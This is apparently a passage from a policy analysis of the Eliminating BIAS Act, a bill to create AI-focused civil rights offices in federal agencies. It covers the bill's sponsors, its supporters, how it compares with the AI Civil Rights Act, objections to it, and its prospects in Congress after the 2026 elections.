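Markey first introduced the bill on 12 December 2023 with Senators Cory Booker, Ben Ray Luján, Jeff Merkley, Elizabeth Warren, Peter Welch and Ron Wyden, according to Nextgov's *Senate Democrats seek to establish civil rights offices for AI* (2023). Lee announced a House version on 1 November 2024, nine weeks before that Congress ended.

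| Introduced | Bill | Sponsors at introduction |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | S. 3478 | 7 senators |
| November 2024 | H.R. 10092 | 11 House members |
| January 2026 | S. 3680 | 7 senators |
| January 2026 | H.R. 7110 | 12 House members |

Adam Schiff, who had since entered the Senate, joined the sponsors in 2026, and Luján did not return. Six of Lee's ten House cosponsors from 2024 signed on again at the start, and Jesús García signed on later. Of the other three, Cori Bush had left Congress, Raúl Grijalva had died, and Ayanna Pressley has not signed the 2026 bill. Pressley helped lead a stronger AI bill the month before, so she is unlikely to object to this bill's aims.

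By September 2026, Jahana Hayes, Greg Casar, André Carson and Frederica Wilson had also joined, bringing the House total to 17, according to the U.S. Congress record. The Senate total was still seven. One of the House supporters, Eleanor Holmes Norton, represents the District of Columbia and cannot vote on a bill's final passage.

Republican control of Congress only partly explains why the bill has not advanced. The first version also stayed in committee in 2024, when Democrats controlled the Senate.

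### The case for the bill

Markey argues that the federal government should lead by example as AI influences more decisions about housing, health care and public services. Lee argues that AI has the same biases as people and may amplify them if nobody oversees it.

A 2023 figure supports the sponsors' claim that many agencies lack a civil rights office. Nextgov reported that the Justice Department counted roughly 30 such offices across the government. The 2025 AI inventory includes at least 41 agencies, so some agencies that use AI probably had no office on the department's list, even before the cuts of 2025.

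The bill's endorsers emphasize different benefits. David Brody, an attorney at the nonprofit Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, argued in the group's statement (2023) that having to report harms would give agencies an incentive to find and prevent them. This is plausible, since an official who must describe a tool's risks to Congress may prefer to fix them first. But because the bill requires no measurements, an agency could also avoid embarrassment by not testing its tools.

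The National Urban League, a civil rights organization, likes the bill's combination of technologists, reports to Congress and a working group across agencies. New America's Open Technology Institute, a policy group, writes of "empowering" civil rights offices. That wording is generous, because the bill would give the offices staff and duties but no new powers over algorithms.

Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children's use of technology, says people need strong safeguards to trust the government's use of AI. The bill would do more to build trust if it required agencies to publish the reports.

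JustLeadershipUSA (2026), a group led by formerly incarcerated people, objects to the administration's push to make states hand over personal data about people who receive public assistance. It fears that agencies will feed the data into algorithms nobody monitors. The bill would require civil rights offices to report on the risks of such algorithms, but it would not stop the data transfers.

The bill's list of named supporters has shrunk. *Rep. Summer Lee Introducing the Eliminating BIAS Act with Senator Ed Markey* (2024), published by Lee's office, listed 23 organizations. The January 2026 announcement named 11, all from the earlier list. The other 12 have not necessarily withdrawn their support. Common Cause and UnidosUS, for example, endorsed Markey's stronger bill in December 2025.

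### The sponsors' examples of biased algorithms

Most of the examples in the announcement from Senator Markey's office concern companies. The announcement mentions algorithms that hid job advertisements from people of certain gender identities, blocked advertisements for clothing made for disabled people, and charged members of minority groups higher interest rates.

These examples are still relevant to agencies that regulate companies, such as bank regulators. But they are weak evidence that agencies themselves misuse algorithms, which is the problem the bill's supporters mention most often.

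The announcement also says that facial recognition has its highest error rates for Black women. This is true of some algorithms but not all (see the section on face matching).

Lee's 2024 announcement included two better examples that the 2026 announcement omits. The Department of Veterans Affairs predicted patients' health using a Care Assessment Needs score that underestimated the risks for Black veterans. The National Institute of Corrections, part of the Justice Department, promoted risk assessment tools despite evidence that they were biased against Black defendants. The IRS audit study would also have been a strong example.

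### The AI Civil Rights Act and Markey's wider agenda

Markey and Representative Yvette Clarke of New York reintroduced the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act on 2 December 2025. It would regulate the companies in the sponsors' examples. The first version, from September 2024, also died in committee, according to Government Executive's *Democrats bring back AI civil rights bill*. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) showed no progress on the 2025 version beyond introduction by 3 August 2026.

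| | Eliminating BIAS Act | AI Civil Rights Act |
|---|---|---|
| Main duties fall on | Federal agencies | Developers of algorithms and organizations that use them |
| Bans discrimination by algorithm | No | Yes |
| Requires testing | No | Yes, with independent audits |
| Lets people appeal to a human | No | Yes |
| Enforcement | Congress's existing powers | Federal Trade Commission |
| New right to sue | No | Yes |
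| Sponsors at introduction | 7 senators, 12 House members | 5 senators, 22 House members |

The stronger bill, the AI Civil Rights Act, also has much broader outside support. *Jayapal, Markey, Clarke, Lee Reintroduce AI Civil Rights Act* (2025), from Representative Jayapal's office, lists the NAACP, the American Civil Liberties Union and the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, among the bill's endorsers. Unions have an interest in rules for the software employers use to hire and fire, and the Eliminating BIAS Act would not change those rules.

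Stan (2026), in *Ed Markey's AI accountability bills take on Big Tech*, reported that Markey included both bills in a package of proposals in July 2026. The *AI Accountability Agenda* from Markey's office has six parts, which cover workers, children, civil rights, health care, data centers and taxes, and lists 11 bills, most of which would regulate companies. The Eliminating BIAS Act is the only one mainly about how federal agencies staff their own oversight.

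The agenda illustrates its civil rights part with the case of a Massachusetts woman whom a landlord rejected as a tenant in 2021 because an algorithm had given her a low score. She showed 16 years of on-time rent payments but was told that nobody could override the score. She sued and settled.

Under the AI Civil Rights Act, she could have appealed to a person, and the developer would have had to assess the algorithm for bias before releasing it. The Eliminating BIAS Act would not have helped her directly. At most, a civil rights office at the Department of Housing and Urban Development could have warned Congress about tenant-scoring software in general. The department's fair housing office has shrunk dramatically since January 2025, according to Walk, so even that might have been difficult without new staff.

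### Objections and replies

No one appears to have published opposition to the Eliminating BIAS Act itself. FedScoop's *Lawmakers call for civil rights offices at agencies* quotes no critic, and opponents have little reason to organize against a bill that has never had a committee vote. The main objections come from disputes over similar measures.

Homeland Security complained of bureaucracy when it laid off its civil rights staff in 2025. Some critics of the 2024 health care rule argued that existing law was enough. A similar objection to this bill would be that agencies already have AI officers, AI boards and, in many cases, civil rights offices.

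The bill would duplicate less existing work than it may seem to. An existing office could meet the bill's requirements by hiring technical experts, and agencies' current AI officers and boards mostly depend on White House rules that a president can withdraw. Small agencies have a stronger objection, because some would have to set up an office to oversee very few algorithms.

The cost could be modest. If 56 agencies each hired three specialists at $200,000 a year in pay and benefits, the total would be $33.6 million a year. The staffing and pay figures are assumptions. By comparison, Homeland Security's civil rights office had a budget of $48.4 million before the cuts. The Congressional Budget Office normally estimates a bill's cost only after a committee approves it.

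The Trump administration objects more broadly that rules on government AI slow its adoption. This objection is weak against the Eliminating BIAS Act because the bill's offices could not delay a system or order a test. It is stronger against the AI Civil Rights Act, which would require companies to complete an assessment before using an algorithm for important decisions.

The same lack of power leaves the bill open to the opposite complaint, that it is too weak. Even the Lawyers' Committee called the 2023 version an "important first step". Markey's agenda calls for "enforceable protections", but this bill contains none that a person harmed by an algorithm could use.

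Supporters can reply that technical staff would strengthen offices that already have enforcement powers, such as the one at Health and Human Services, and that reports could give Congress the evidence to pass stronger laws. That reply is reasonable for agencies with such powers, but weak for an advisory agency or one whose leaders want the civil rights office to stay quiet. The sponsors could strengthen the bill without slowing AI adoption much by requiring measurements and publication but not letting the offices block anything.

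The disagreement about what counts as bias is harder to resolve. FedScoop reported that Republicans who worry about biased AI are usually concerned about censorship or the promotion of certain political views. The White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan called for agencies to buy large language models only from developers who ensure their models are free from "top-down ideological bias". Trump's order against "woke AI" pursued the same policy.

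Representative Harriet Hageman, a Wyoming Republican, has a bill that reflects this concern, the Preventing AI Censorship Act. According to Steptoe, it would let citizens sue if federal employees pressured an AI provider to limit its outputs in violation of the First Amendment. If both bills became law, civil rights offices might hesitate to ask a supplier to change a chatbot's answers, even though most such requests would probably be lawful.

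Democrats are more concerned about unequal results. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Charlotte Burrows (2026) defends disparate impact as a way to ask whether a screening tool measures what a job requires. She used to enforce that law as chair of the EEOC, but her question is a good one regardless of a person's politics.

But the administration is moving further from her position. It has withdrawn more than 100 Education Department guidance documents, including one on AI bias, Klein (2026) reported on 3 December 2026 in *Trump Administration Scraps Biden-Era Guidance on AI Bias in Schools*.

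A compromise might add political opinion to the bill's list of protected characteristics, which could win some Republican support. The risk for the sponsors is that an administration could then tell its offices to spend most of their time on political bias in chatbots and little on software used for benefits or policing.

### Prospects after the November 2026 elections

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. With four weeks left and no recorded committee action, the bill will almost certainly lapse, and the sponsors would have to introduce it again.

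Both lead sponsors will return to the next Congress. Markey won another six-year term with 63 percent of the vote, according to Ruiz-Macias (2026), in *Healey, Markey Cruise to Reelection in Massachusetts Midterms*. Lee won by more than 25 percentage points, according to the Associated Press' *Democrats win the U.S. House and Senate* (2026). At least one House cosponsor, Dwight Evans of Philadelphia, is leaving. Chris Rabb won his seat, according to CBS News' *Democratic socialist Chris Rabb wins House seat in Pennsylvania's 3rd Congressional District* (2026).

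Democrats will have 56 Senate seats, counting two independents who sit with them, and an estimated 259 of the 435 House seats. That gives them control of the committees that have held the bill. But as Stevenson (2026), in *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?*, explains, two obstacles remain:

- **The filibuster.** Senators can prolong debate to prevent a vote, and ending the debate normally takes 60 votes. Democrats would need four Republicans.
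- **The veto.** If every member voted, overriding Trump would take 67 senators and 290 House members. Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and 31 House Republicans.

Lotz (2026) reported in *The new battle for Congress* that Trump has promised to use the veto freely. A president can also let a bill become law by leaving it unsigned for ten days while Congress is in session, but Trump is unlikely to do that with this bill because he opposes disparate-impact liability.

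Philip Wallach of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, told Stevenson that veto-proof majorities were no longer inconceivable, especially for bills that return authority from the president to Congress. The sponsors could present their bill partly as one of these, because it would give congressional committees regular reports on how agencies use AI. A narrower version that required only the reports, without the new offices, would probably attract more Republicans.

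The bill will have to compete with other priorities for time in Congress. House Democrats plan to begin with health care and the war with Iran, according to ABC News' *House Democrats will start their majority focused on boosting healthcare* (2026). Lee hopes to bring home money for medical research, affordable housing, the environment and infrastructure, Wolfson reported in *Q&A* (2026).

Civil rights offices may still get attention. In November, Representative Bobby Scott of Virginia introduced a bill to return the Education Department's civil rights office from the Justice Department, where the administration had moved it. Klein (2026), in *Top House Democrat Launches Bid to Undo Trump's Ed. Dept. Scramble*, described the bill as a sign of the party's priorities. Scott's bill could be a good place to add a requirement for technical experts, though only for one department. The Eliminating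 BIAS Act might have a similar effect by itself, since it would require the Education Department to have its own office.

No larger bill appears to contain the Eliminating BIAS Act's text, but attaching it to one may be its best route into law. One candidate is the annual defense policy bill, which Congress passed over Trump's veto in January 2021. Another is a spending bill, which Congress used to create Homeland Security's detention ombudsman. Budget reconciliation, which avoids the filibuster, would be a poor fit because it is for taxes and spending.

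If the bill became part of a larger package, Republicans could demand limits on state AI laws in return for the civil rights offices. In December 2025 Markey said technology companies were lobbying to use the defense bill to stop states from regulating AI, according to Government Executive. He opposes such a ban, and a bipartisan group of 36 attorneys general opposed one in a letter to Congress (GBH, 2025). Markey would probably refuse the trade, because some state laws give people protections that this bill does not.

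Democrats can get some of the bill's benefits without passing it. From January, their committee chairs will be able to hold hearings and subpoena documents without Trump's approval. They could ask ICE for Mobile Fortify's error rates by demographic group, or ask the IRS whether its new audit methods have narrowed the racial gap. They could also subpoena figures that the bill's reports might leave out. But agencies may resist, and they can't provide results for tests they haven't run. The inquiries would also depend on each committee chair's interests, while the bill would require reports every two years under either party.
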